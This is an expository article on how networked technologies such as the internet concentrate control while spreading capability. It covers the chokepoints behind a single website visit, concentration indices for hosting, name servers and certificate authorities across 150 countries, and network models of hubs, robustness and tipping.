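# Concentration and distribution of control in networked technologies

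## What control and capability mean in a network

A networked technology is one that people use through connections and equipment they share with others, such as the telephone system, the electricity grid or the internet. These technologies tend to create hubs, points on which a large share of the other participants depend, and whoever runs a hub can watch, charge or cut off many people. At the same time, the technologies tend to give individuals abilities that once required an organisation. For example, a person with a phone can now reach an audience that used to require a newspaper or a broadcaster.

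The internet distributes capability widely while concentrating control, which can look like a contradiction. Almost anyone with a connection can publish to the world, and ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are now online. Yet a few firms and governments can silence or observe millions of those people at a time. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (Access Now, 2026), a survey by a digital rights organisation and its partners, recorded at least 313 deliberate internet shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, the highest number so far. The number of separate parties involved in even a trivial use of the internet helps explain how both can be true of one network.

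### One visit to a small website

Suppose a retired teacher runs a website where she posts notes on her town council's meetings, and a neighbour opens it on his phone. The page appears in about a second.

His phone's traffic goes first to his access provider, the company that sells him his connection for a monthly fee. The provider can identify the traffic of all its customers and can refuse to carry any of it. Hall, Aaron and colleagues note in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* that access providers are also convenient for a government, which can easily list them and usually has legal authority over them. If the connection to the teacher's site is encrypted, the provider cannot read the notes, but it can still see the numerical address the phone is contacting and often the site's name, because browsers commonly send that name unencrypted when they open a connection.

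Before it can contact the site, the phone has to find that numerical address using the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. As Wicinski (2021) describes in *DNS Privacy Considerations*, the phone sends its query to a resolver, a server that for most households belongs to the access provider. The resolver queries one of the root servers at the top of the directory, which refers it to the servers for the ending of the site's name (.org, say). Those refer it to the servers responsible for the teacher's own name, which return the address. Resolvers store recent answers, so the servers higher up receive only some of the queries, while the resolver receives nearly all of them. These queries can be sensitive. Wicinski's example is that the Alcoholics Anonymous website is public, but the fact that a particular person visits it should not be. In 2021 almost all lookups were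 still unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could learn which site someone was visiting even when the page itself was encrypted.

The resolver's operator can also block the visit by returning a false address or none. This block is fairly weak because the neighbour can switch to a different resolver. When Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube this way in March 2014, people got round it so easily that Twitter became more popular, until access providers blocked the numerical addresses too. The teacher is more vulnerable at the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with the same ending as hers. She pays a yearly fee for her name, and as Hall and colleagues describe, a legal procedure can force a registry to transfer a name to somebody else.

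Once the phone has the address, it sends its request, which may cross several networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and traffic follows these announcements rather than a centrally planned route. Smaller networks generally pay larger ones to carry their traffic. An operator on the path can copy or drop the traffic, most obviously at international gateways and at the exchange points where many networks meet. A network far from the path can also interfere by announcing false routes. Pakistan Telecom did this to YouTube in 2008 at its government's request. The announcement leaked abroad, and for hours networks in other countries sent their YouTube traffic to Pakistan.

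The request then arrives at the machine that stores the council notes. The teacher probably rents space on it from a hosting company, which can log every visitor's address and the pages they ask for, and can suspend her account. A government that cannot read the encrypted traffic can instead seize the machine or order the company to block access. In many countries, a copyright holder can also send the company a legal demand to take material down.

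Before it sends the page, the server presents a security certificate, a signed statement that it represents the teacher's domain name. A certificate authority issued it, perhaps for a fee, though free certificates are common. The authority learns little about individual readers, but it can revoke the certificate, leaving the site unable to prove its identity. A government might also force an authority to issue a false certificate, which an interceptor could use to pose as the site and read the traffic.

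The browser comes last. It checks the certificate against a list of authorities that its maker accepts, and warns the neighbour if the check fails. Since the page is decrypted on the phone, the browser and any other software with enough access to the device can read or alter all of it. Some censors therefore require filtering software on personal devices, although it is hard to impose at scale and people can often get around it.

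Publishing requires no permission in advance, and nobody reviewed the teacher's notes before she posted them. But the visit needs every one of these parties to do its part, so any of them can still prevent it by refusing to cooperate afterwards. Some are harder to replace than others. The neighbour can change his browser in a minute, and the teacher can move to another host if she has kept a copy of her files, but only one registry keeps the list of domain names with her ending.

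*The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) sorts the internet's control points into four groups: access, naming, trust and reputation. The access provider, the directory and the certificate authority belong to the first three, respectively. Reputation matters more in email, where a large provider can decide that a small one's messages are junk. Governments seldom run any of these points themselves. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, argues that laws, procurement and research funding shape the internet indirectly, by influencing the actors who shape it directly. He therefore asks who can exercise direct control, what options they have, and how others can influence them. In the Pakistani case, a telephone company exercised direct control by announcing a false route in response to a government request.

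The parties to the visit can also be roughly ordered by what engineers call layers, levels of technology on which others are built. Cables are at the bottom, followed by addresses and routes, then hosting, then applications such as the website. Those who control a lower layer mostly have power over the layers above it. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that a network provider can block, slow down or change a particular service running over its network, for reasons such as financial or political ones, and so push people towards a rival service. The service has no equivalent power over the cables. Encryption reduces the provider's power but does not remove it, because a provider that cannot tell one service's traffic from another's can still stop all of it. An application can also become a layer, as when a social network serves as infrastructure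 for the people who write on it.

### Shapes of network and kinds of centralization

The hope for a network without a centre is older than the internet. Baran (1964) looked for a communication system that would keep working after an enemy attack. His study, *On Distributed Communications*, was written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, and distinguished three layouts. In a centralized network, every station connects to one switching point, and losing that point cuts off everyone. A decentralized network links several such centres, so communication does not always rely on a single point, but losing a few important ones can still break the network apart. In a distributed network, each station connects to its neighbours in a mesh, so messages can travel around damaged parts.

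He tested the mesh on a simulated grid of 324 stations, measuring the share that survived an attack and stayed in contact with the largest surviving group. With about three links per station, the grid lost almost no stations beyond those physically destroyed, even in very heavy attacks. Adding more links helped little.

This result concerns equipment and holds regardless of who owns it. All 324 stations could belong to one company. AT&T ran the American long-distance telephone network of the time, which was decentralized in Baran's sense. That layout would have done little to reassure someone worried about wiretaps or prices.

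In RFC 9518, published in December 2023 in the series internet engineers use for standards and commentary, Nottingham calls an internet function centralized when one entity, or a small group of them, has the exclusive ability to "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" the way it runs or the way people use it. The entity might be a person, a group or a corporation. He deliberately uses "function" broadly, to cover social networking and the supply of connections in a particular town as well as technical protocols. The panopticon effect, in his terms, is the knowledge gained by whoever can observe the traffic through a hub, and the chokepoint effect is the power gained by whoever can deny others use of the hub.

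Nottingham's definition mostly covers economic centralization, where a function has few suppliers and its users have no good substitute. He distinguishes this from technical and political centralization. Technical centralization is a single point of failure, such as one cable or one server, which engineers usually address by adding duplicates. Political centralization exists where a country can control how a function operates across the whole internet.

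These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. A large cloud company, which rents out computing from its own data centres, keeps many duplicate machines, so it has few single points of failure in the ordinary sense. But the duplicates tend to run the same software under the same management, and a fault in either can spread to all of them. The company also decides whom it serves, however many machines it has.

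An outage is evidence that people depend on a hub, but control requires that somebody be able to choose whether the hub serves them. *Outage Chaos* (Grant and Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) describes a couple of weeks in November 2026 in which email, flights, banking and Apple devices were all disrupted. A customer locked out of her bank may be unable to tell whether the cause is a breakdown or a ban.

Some network functions need a centre. Two machines cannot share an internet address without confusing the routing, and a website's name is of little use if it leads to different places in different countries, so somebody has to keep a single authoritative record. Nottingham considers it a matter of judgement when a centre is worth having, and worries most about centres that are unnecessary, unaccountable, or impossible for users to displace.

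### Control and capability vary separately

Control is the power to observe, permit, refuse, alter or charge for what others do with a technology. Capability is what a person or group can accomplish with it, whether or not someone else could stop them. More of one does not necessarily mean less of the other, as a few cases show.

A writer with a large following on a social platform can reach an audience that few people could reach before the internet, but the platform can end this by closing her account. A designer who edits pictures on his own laptop with free software (software whose licence lets anyone run, study, change and share it) may be equally capable at his own work. Once he has downloaded the program, its developers have no practical way to watch him, charge him or make him stop using it.

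When a household can buy electricity from only one company, supply is as concentrated as it can be. But if the law requires the company to serve every customer who pays, at a price a regulator approves, it can meter and bill customers but cannot punish those it dislikes by cutting off their power. A social platform with several competitors may have more freedom to refuse people. The number of suppliers alone is therefore a poor guide to control, and the household's protection depends on how well courts and regulators enforce the law.

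A person can also have neither control nor capability. Access Now records that Tanzania's authorities imposed a five-day internet blackout during the October 2025 elections. A voter there could no longer use the internet and had no control over the network with which to restore her access. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) lists other shutdowns from the same autumn, including a nationwide one in Cameroon, and reports that in all cases but one the authorities offered no official justification or even acknowledgement. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, describes less complete forms of control, in which governments slow connections or restore them selectively. This leaves people with some capability while shaping what they can see and say.

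So the figures for people online and for shutdowns can both rise in the same year without contradiction. The first roughly indicates capability, and the second counts one way of exercising control. Anyone who claims that the internet has "given power to individuals" needs to specify whether they mean capability or control.

The meaning of capability has also changed. *A social embedding of network security* recalls that in the early days people understood user empowerment as the ability to write and run any code they wanted. Most users today lack the skills for that and depend on others, so the paper proposes choice among providers, services, software and hardware as a better measure. This is reasonable for a mass public, but it makes a user's power depend on the market rather than on her own skill. Choice also helps her less if all the available providers would refuse the same thing.

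### Revocable access and possession

The writer and the designer also differ in a way that matters a great deal for newer technologies. Her capability is revocable access, which a supplier or a government can withdraw, whereas he possesses the thing he uses. A simple test is to ask what would still work the day after the supplier closed the account.

Most real cases mix possession with revocable access. The teacher possesses her council notes if she keeps them on her own computer, but she has only revocable access to her hosting and domain name. A program on a laptop may stop working if it has to check in with its maker's server, so its buyer only partly possesses it. Possession also doesn't protect users from the law. A government can forbid the use of something it can't switch off, but it then has to find the users one at a time, which is slower and more expensive than contacting a hub.

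The same distinction applies to AI models. Many people use them through a company's servers, and the company can close their accounts. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone with a copy and a computer able to run it has something closer to possession. The developer cannot recall the copy, which protects the user but is a problem for everyone else if the model turns out to be dangerous. People disagree about how far such models distribute control.

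The stakes also depend on how many activities rely on the technology. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Someone who loses access to a single-purpose tool can usually find another way to do its one task, but someone who loses access to a general-purpose technology loses many uses at once, along with whatever other people have built on the assumption that everyone has it.

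## How concentration is measured, and what the internet shows

The teacher's website needs a host, name servers (the machines that give out its numerical address) and a certificate authority. Several research teams have counted how many companies provide these services for the rest of the web. Their figures differ a lot, mostly because they count different things.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

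The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest suppliers, often the top five, but it can mislead because it ignores how that share is divided among them. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) compares Azerbaijan with Hong Kong. In each place, five companies host 59 per cent of the most popular websites. But Azerbaijan's two largest hosts have 42 and 5 per cent, while Hong Kong's have 33 and 12 per cent, so Azerbaijan depends more heavily on a single firm.

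Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four hosts have 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.28. A hundred hosts with 1 per cent each give 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and a monopoly gives 1. Squaring gives extra weight to large suppliers, so a host with 40 per cent of the market adds four times as much to the index as a host with 20 per cent.

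The reciprocal of the index is easier to picture. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI industry's supply chains, explains that it can be read as an equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. For the four hosts, that number is 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

American competition authorities multiply the index by 10,000. On the 0-to-1 scale, the guidance in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* treats a market between 0.10 and 0.18 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated. The upper threshold was 0.25 before 2023, and some internet studies still use it. These thresholds exist to help officials judge mergers, and crossing 0.18 has no particular effect on website owners who use hosts in that market.

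### Hosts, names and certificates in 150 countries

Habib and her colleagues at Stanford University started from a different idea and arrived at almost the same formula. They imagined a web in which every site has its own provider, and measured how far each country's web is from it. They use this imaginary web only as a zero point, and do not regard it as ideal or even possible.

Their measure of distance is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one set of piles of earth into another. Work here means the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose a country has C websites and one provider serves a of them, which makes a pile of height a. To decentralize this pile, each of its a sites has to move to a pile of height 1, and the team sets the length of that move at (a − 1)/C. The whole pile therefore takes a(a − 1)/C of work. Adding up the work for all providers,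 and dividing by C to keep the result between 0 and 1, gives

centralization score = sum of (a/C)² over all providers − 1/C

Since a/C is a provider's share, the score is the HHI minus 1/C. If ten sites are split 4, 2, 2 and 2 among four hosts, the score is 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.18. With 10,000 sites, the correction is only 0.0001, so the two measures are practically equal. The derivation is still useful because other researchers can change its parts. For instance, the Stanford team counted all sites equally, but others could give busy sites more weight.

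They took the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries from Google's data on users of its Chrome browser, 588,000 different domains in all. In May 2023 they looked up the address and name servers of each site and identified the organisations running those networks. They also connected to each site to see which authority had issued its certificate. The final version covers a fourth layer, the endings of domain names, only in an appendix. An earlier version, *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* by Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), gave it the same prominence as the other three.

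| Layer | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0.143 | Iran, 0.041 | Thailand, 0.355 |
| Name servers | 0.138 | Czechia, 0.039 | Indonesia, 0.376 |
| Certificate authorities | 0.201 | Taiwan, 0.131 | Slovakia, 0.330 |
| Endings of names | 0.326 | Kyrgyzstan, 0.147 | United States, 0.585 |

A "host" in these figures is the company that delivers the page to the reader, which may not be the one that stores the original. Many sites use a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of pages on machines close to readers and absorbs attacks. Cloudflare, an American company that runs a very large one, serves 60 per cent of Thailand's top sites, and this share accounts for nearly all of Thailand's score. No host serves more than 14 per cent of Iran's top sites, and it takes 80 hosts to cover 90 per cent of them. Thailand's hosting is as concentrated as if about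 3 hosts had equal shares, and Iran's as if about 24 did.

The number of hosts explains little of this. Thailand has 328 and Iran 444, both among the six lowest counts, while the United States has 834 and the median score. The share of a country's web that the biggest firms serve matters more. Cloudflare is the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon is, and the dominance of these two firms correlates strongly with a country's score (0.90, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Countries that use large regional hosts more tend to be less concentrated, but there are exceptions. One local company hosts 22 per cent of the top sites in Bulgaria and another hosts the same share in Lithuania, though neither company would stand out in a worldwide ranking.

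Concentration in name servers closely tracks concentration in hosting because most sites get both from the same company. Cloudflare usually requires its content delivery customers to use its name servers, so a single purchase can add to concentration at two layers.

The sites in the study used only 45 certificate authorities, and seven of these accounted for 98 per cent of sites. Slovakia has the third-lowest score for hosting but the highest for certificates, because 55 per cent of its top sites use Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues certificates free. An authority is of little use unless browsers accept it, which limits newcomers. When several Western authorities left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state set up its own, but the major browsers never accepted it.

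More certificate authorities might not be better. Habib points out in *Characterizing Internet Centralization vs Regionalization* that many small ones struggle to meet the operational requirements, and that moderate centralization leaves attackers fewer targets. A high score may therefore be acceptable for the sake of security at this layer, though it still leaves most countries dependent on authorities in the United States.

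The team repeated the hosting measurements in May 2025 and found little overall change, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores. This mainly means that countries kept their relative positions. Cloudflare's share rose in all but four countries, and the average rise was 3.8 percentage points. Brazil changed most. Cloudflare's share of its top sites rose from 36 to 46 per cent, and the country's score rose from 0.145 to 0.235. Russia's score fell slightly, from 0.055 to 0.050, as the share of its top sites on Russian hosts grew from 50 to 56 per cent. The lists of popular sites had changed a lot in two years, so some of these movements may reflect changes in what people visit rather than in where sites are hosted.

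### Why other counts differ

Earlier studies mostly reported the shares of the largest firms. Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues (2021), in *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation*, examined every domain they could find under 19 domain endings, about 150 million by 2021. Five American companies hosted more than a third of them, a share that had grown only slightly since 2017. But local companies did most of the hosting under most of the national endings.

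Popular sites gave higher figures. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (Wang, MacMillan and colleagues, 2021, later updated with data from September 2022) found that five firms hosted about 60 per cent of the home pages of the 10,000 most popular domains worldwide. Amazon was the only name-server supplier for 24.1 per cent of the domains, and Cloudflare for 13.0 per cent. The leaders' share drops again with a longer list. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (Boeira, Scheid and colleagues, 2023) found that the ten largest name-server companies handled about 30 per cent of the top million domains in early 2023.

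Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann made a more recent count in *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), looking up the top million domains in February 2026. Cloudflare had 40.0 per cent of the address records they could match to an owner, and Amazon had 16.9 per cent. The squares of these two shares alone add up to 0.19, which is above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Shares again varied with popularity. Amazon's was about twice as large among the top thousand sites as in the full million, whereas Cloudflare's was 14.5 per cent among the top thousand and 37.6 per cent overall. Gundelach and colleagues think smaller sites choose Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans. They counted addresses rather than sites, so a site with several addresses counts more than once.

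*Market Concentration*, a tracker kept by the non-profit Internet Society, puts the HHI for web hosting across all websites at 0.03, far below the 0.19 from Gundelach and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from how each defines the market. The tracker treats content delivery as a separate market, with an HHI of 0.67, while Gundelach and colleagues credited Cloudflare with every address on its network. Separating the two markets makes sense for finding out which companies store websites, but a reader trying to reach a page depends just as much on the company that delivers it.

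The choice of what counts as one supplier also affects the result. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) measured news concentration in several countries by domain, by the owner of each domain, and by the ultimate owner. Concentration was higher by owner than by domain, but fell again when measured by ultimate owner. Because such choices matter, differences between hosting studies from different years don't establish a trend. The studies consistently show that a few firms have very large shares of the popular web. Evidence that concentration is increasing is more limited. The best is the Stanford team's finding about Cloudflare, because the team used the same method twice.

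### What shares cannot show

Suppose ten hosting companies each have a tenth of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.10, which suggests low concentration. But if all ten rent their machines from the same data-centre company, that company can shut down the whole market. The index doesn't capture this dependence because it is calculated only from the ten companies' market shares.

Real dependencies of this kind are common. Boeira and colleagues found that amazon.com used name servers run by Oracle, a competitor, even though Amazon is one of the largest suppliers of name servers. Wang and colleagues mention that GitHub, a code-sharing site, served its own home page but relied on another company, Fastly, for other parts of it. Zembruzki and colleagues summarise a study by Kashaf and colleagues that traced both direct and indirect dependencies. In that study, 89 per cent of the 100,000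 most popular sites depended critically on an outside supplier of name servers, content delivery or certificates. The three leading suppliers of such a service could affect 50 to 70 per cent of the sites. The Stanford scores cover only the last company in the chain, so they may miss a common supplier further back.

Market share is also a poor measure of how easily customers can leave. A host with 60 per cent of the market has limited power over customers who can move to a rival in an afternoon, but a host with 10 per cent may have a great deal of power over a hospital whose software runs only on its machines. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) cites observers who believe that European governments and companies rarely manage to move a service even from one American cloud supplier to another. If they are right, having three or four large cloud companies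 to choose from protects these customers less than it would if switching were easy.

A concentration index also doesn't measure who has legal authority over the suppliers. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* gives the example of the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from providers subject to American jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. Ten American hosts with equal shares would produce a low index, but all of them would be subject to the Act. Certificate issuers can also be concentrated in one jurisdiction. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that certificate authorities in the United States had issued 75.9 per cent of the certificates for the European Union domains it examined, and 77.8 per cent for those of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

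Habib and colleagues also calculated each country's insularity, the fraction of its top sites whose provider is based in the same country. Insularity for hosting is 92.1 per cent in the United States and averages 3 per cent in Africa. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest concentration of the 150 countries, but only 4 per cent of its top sites use a local host and 33 per cent use Russian ones. A dispute with Russia could therefore affect its internet users more than the failure of any single company.

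A high local share has its own dangers. In Iran, domestic companies host 64.8 per cent of the country's top sites, the largest local share after that of the United States, and the state has legal authority over all of these companies. Its orders may take longer to enforce across dozens of hosts, but each host still has to obey them. The state also controls the underlying network, including the gateways that carry traffic in and out of the country. During protests over fuel prices in November 2019, it cut nearly all of Iran's connections to the outside internet for about a week. Domestic hosting may have made the shutdown less disruptive for the government, since local sites could keep working while foreign ones were unreachable.

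Thai sites depend on Cloudflare far more than Iranian sites depend on any one company, so the hosting scores correctly rank Thailand as more concentrated. But Thailand's government has less direct authority over Cloudflare than Iran's has over an Iranian host. A dissident choosing where to publish would therefore also need to know whose orders the host must follow and who runs the gateways.

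## Why networks grow hubs

Cloudflare serves 60 per cent of Thailand's most popular websites, although no law or technical standard requires Thai sites to use it. Several mechanisms can produce a hub this large from many separate choices. Each mechanism favours different members of a network and stops under different conditions, so knowing which one is at work helps in judging whether a hub will last.

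### Preferential attachment

In preferential attachment, new members of a growing network link most often to members that already have many links. For example, someone making a web page is more likely to link to a site she has heard of, and she is more likely to have heard of a site that many others link to. Statisticians had studied such processes for decades before *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) made the idea famous by applying it to networks.

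The Barabási–Albert model starts with a few members. At each step, one newcomer joins and makes m links to existing members, choosing them with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. A member with ten links is therefore ten times as likely to receive the next link as a member with one.

After t steps the network has about mt links. Each link has two ends, so the members' link counts add up to 2mt, and a member with k links has a chance of k/(2mt) of receiving any particular new link. Since m new links arrive at each step, its count grows on average by

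m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) per step

The network itself grows by a fraction 1/t at each step, so in proportion a member's links grow half as fast as the network. When the network quadruples in size, the member's links double. A member that joined at step s with m links therefore has, at step t,

k = m√(t/s)

Suppose each newcomer makes two links and the network has reached 10,000 members. The member that joined at step 100 has on average 2 × √(10,000/100) = 20 links, the one that joined at step 2,500 has 4, and the newest has 2. So the members with more than 20 links are those that joined before step 100, or 1 per cent of the total. In general, if each newcomer makes m links and the network has t members, those with more than k links joined before step m²t/k² and make up m²/k² of the network. The share with exactly k links is the rate at which m²/k² falls as k rises, which is 2m²/k³, so doubling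 k divides that share by eight.

A distribution that falls as a fixed power of k is a power law, and network scientists call a network scale-free if its link counts follow one. The derivation above works with averages, but Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found the exact shares for a network in which each newcomer makes one link, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*. The share of members with k links is 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)), so two thirds have one link and a sixth have two. In a network of a million members, about 200 would have 100 links or more. If newcomers instead chose uniformly at random, the share with k links would be 1/2ᵏ, and the best-connected member of the million would have only about 20 links.

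Barabási and Albert also tested growth and preference separately. With growth alone, the model produced practically no large hubs. With preference alone, it produced a power law at first, but as links accumulated, every member eventually became connected to every other.

The outcome also depends on the strength of the preference. Krapivsky and colleagues found that if it is weaker than proportional, some members are better connected than others but none dominates, and if it is stronger, a single member ends up linked to nearly all the rest. It can be hard to tell from data how strong the preference is. In a set of 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited had 8,904 citations, which fits both a proportional preference and a slightly weaker one. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) showed that a stronger-than-proportional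 preference can also produce networks that look scale-free for a very long time, and can reproduce the structure of the internet. A network with several hubs today may therefore be growing by a process that would eventually leave only one.

The simplest form of the model predicts that the oldest members become the largest hubs. Google launched after several other search engines but became a larger hub than they did, so age cannot be the whole explanation.

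### Do real networks fit the model?

Barabási and Albert reported power laws in several real networks. Their simple model gives an exponent of 3, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls as 1/k³. For the real networks, they estimated exponents of about 2.1 for links between web pages, 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together and 4 for an electricity grid. They showed that changes to the model could produce exponents other than 3.

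The largest test came twenty years later, when Broido and Clauset collected 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life for *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019). For each network they fitted the best power law to the most connected members, checked whether it was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other distributions. Only 4 per cent of the data sets met their strictest definition of scale-free, and 49 per cent met none of their definitions. In 88 per cent, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve, fitted at least as well as a power law.

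Holme (2019) argues in *Rare and everywhere* that part of the dispute that followed is about definitions. *A spliced preferential attachment model for degree distributions in networks* (2025) recounts that Voitalov and colleagues found scale-free networks to be much more common once they allowed departures from a pure power law. Lee and colleagues later found many networks that follow a power law for most members but have fewer extremely large hubs than the power law implies. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that a real network's limited size can hide an underlying power law, causing standard tests to wrongly reject it.

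The fitted exponents are also sensitive to small choices in the fitting. In theory, an exponent below 3 means that the variance of the link counts keeps rising as the network grows, which helps to determine how well the network survives random failures. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted the networks that Broido and Clauset had used. Any such fit needs a cutoff in the number of links, and several members often have exactly that number. In about 10 per cent of cases, changing how many of these tied members were included moved the estimate across 3.

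A log-normal network can also have very large hubs, so Broido and Clauset's result does not imply that hubs are rare. It does weaken the argument that a network's shape reveals how it grew. They point out that processes other than preferential attachment also produce power laws, and that some forms of preferential attachment do not. A count of links is therefore poor evidence that popularity alone made Cloudflare or Google large.

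Some networks have few hubs because each member can make only a limited number of connections. *Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* (2026) attributes departures from the power law in hip-hop and academia to such limits. A musician can record with only so many others in a year, whereas a website can receive any number of links without doing anything.

### Random failures and deliberate attacks

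A network with hubs can withstand random failures but is vulnerable to attacks on the hubs. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared a scale-free network, which has hubs, with one whose members all had roughly the same number of links. Each network had 10,000 members and 20,000 links. When they removed 5 per cent of the scale-free network's members at random, the average distance between the remaining members did not change. When they removed the best-connected 5 per cent instead, it doubled. The scale-free network broke apart once they had removed about 18 per cent of its members, starting with the best connected. The more even network broke apart at about 28 per cent, and it made little difference whether they removed members at random or started with the best connected.

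In the one-link network that Krapivsky and colleagues solved, two thirds of the members have only the link they made on joining, so nobody else relies on them for a connection. A random failure will probably hit one of these members, without disconnecting anyone else. An attacker who knows the network can target the few members that keep the rest connected.

Albert and colleagues then used a map of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the internet, such as those of access providers and universities. Randomly removing 2.5 per cent of them did not change the average distance, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. Removing about 3 per cent in this way, fewer than 200 networks, broke the map into pieces. This supposed weakness became known as the internet's Achilles' heel.

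Doyle, Alderson and colleagues replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005) that the physical internet looks nothing like the model. A router, a machine that forwards traffic, can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Long cables are expensive, so operators gather traffic from many customers near the edge and send it over a small number of fast lines. Routers with many links therefore sit at the edge, where losing one affects only local users. The main network of Abilene, which connected American universities, was a sparse mesh between 11 cities with no hub.

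Doyle and colleagues built two model networks with the same distribution of links per router. One placed the best-connected routers at the centre, and the other followed engineering practice. The second could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic, because the hubs of the first became congested and left the rest of the network idle. The second also kept working well when it lost its most important routers, and even after heavy damage it performed better than the intact hub-centred network.

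Some of the apparent evidence for central router hubs came from measurement errors. In *Mathematics and the Internet*, Willinger, Alderson and Doyle attributed these errors to traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses a message passes through. One router can have several addresses and appear as several machines. The tool also cannot detect some equipment, so a whole regional network can look like a single router with an enormous number of links.

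The two groups were partly discussing different things. Albert and colleagues removed whole networks from a map, each run by one organisation, while the congestion argument is about single machines. Willinger and colleagues also consider the data on whole networks too poor to support such conclusions. But a company whose router is full can buy another, so congestion limits a company much less than it limits a machine. Doyle and colleagues themselves observe that links between web pages have almost no physical constraint. Their objection is therefore strong against the idea of a few critical machines but much weaker against the idea of a few critical companies.

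The number of links each member has is not enough to predict how a network will fail, even with good data. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) compared maps of the internet's networks with altered versions that kept selected features and found that robustness also depended on whether well-connected networks linked to one another.

*Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) separately tested how the network of computers that run the digital currency Bitcoin depends on cables and on companies. Random cable failures reached the study's critical threshold only after removing 72 to 92 per cent of cables, but an attack on the cables that most routes depend on reached it after removing 20 per cent. An attack on the five networks with the most Bitcoin computers, including those of Amazon and the German host Hetzner, reached it after removing 5 per cent of routing capacity.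 Regulators could carry out such an attack through a coordinated order, but it would not stop Bitcoin, because most of its computers connect through Tor, a system that hides their location.

Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet's main weakness is components that keep working but misbehave. The network copes well when a component disappears, because the routing rules find a way around it. Pakistan Telecom, for example, was able to disrupt YouTube abroad without being one of the internet's major hubs.

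### Network effects and tipping

Popularity can make a service more useful as well as easier to find. A network effect is a rise in a service's value to each user as others join it. Theodore Vail, promoting the American telephone company AT&T in the early twentieth century, argued that subscribers would get the most value from a single telephone company. Under Metcalfe's law, which dates from 1983, a network's value is proportional to the square of its membership, and so roughly proportional to the number of pairs who could communicate. A hundred people on one network form 4,950 pairs, while two separate networks of fifty contain only 2,450 in total. The formula unrealistically treats every pair as equally valuable, but it is not in dispute that a network becomes more valuable to its users as it grows.

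A small lead can decide a market when each new user makes a product more valuable to the others. Suppose 1,000 people use two messaging platforms that differ only in membership, and each member adds one cent a month to the platform's value for every user. Platform A has 520 members and B has 480, so using A is worth $5.20 a month and using B is worth $4.80. Every month a tenth of each platform's members reconsider and choose whichever is worth more. In the first month 48 people leave B and nobody leaves A. A now has 568 members and B has 432, so the gap in value has grown from 40 cents to $1.36. After a year B has about 136 members left. Economists say that such a market has tipped. Because the platforms were otherwise identical, B would have won if it had started with the extra members.

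Differing tastes can keep one platform from taking everyone. Suppose some people like A's design so much that it is worth an extra $20 a month to them, others feel the same about B's, and everyone else is spread evenly in between. A's 40-cent advantage then attracts 51 per cent of the people who reconsider, less than the 52 per cent it already has, so its lead shrinks and the market settles near an even split. If tastes ranged only up to $5 in each direction, the same advantage would attract 54 per cent and A would eventually take everyone. In this example, the outcome changes when the range is $10 in each direction, which equals the value to a user of having all 1,000 people on one platform.

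Using several providers at once also weakens the effect. If a member of B can add an account on A for free, she can reach everyone without leaving B. Many people keep several messaging apps on their phones for this reason. Using several providers works less well when each account takes effort to maintain, as a shop's page with thousands of customer reviews does.

Interoperability, the ability of different services to work together, goes further. If members of A and B can write to each other, either platform is worth $10 a month to everyone, and A's lead is irrelevant. Arkko and Trammell, in *Consolidation, Centralisation, and the Internet Architecture*, use this to explain why the open web differs from social media. Each new website makes the web more valuable to anyone with a browser, whatever the browser, while each new member of a closed social network adds value only to that network.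 They also notice a paradox. The internet lets anyone build an application without permission, and this freedom includes building one that refuses to work with its competitors. (Email is interoperable and has still drifted towards a few large providers, for other reasons.)

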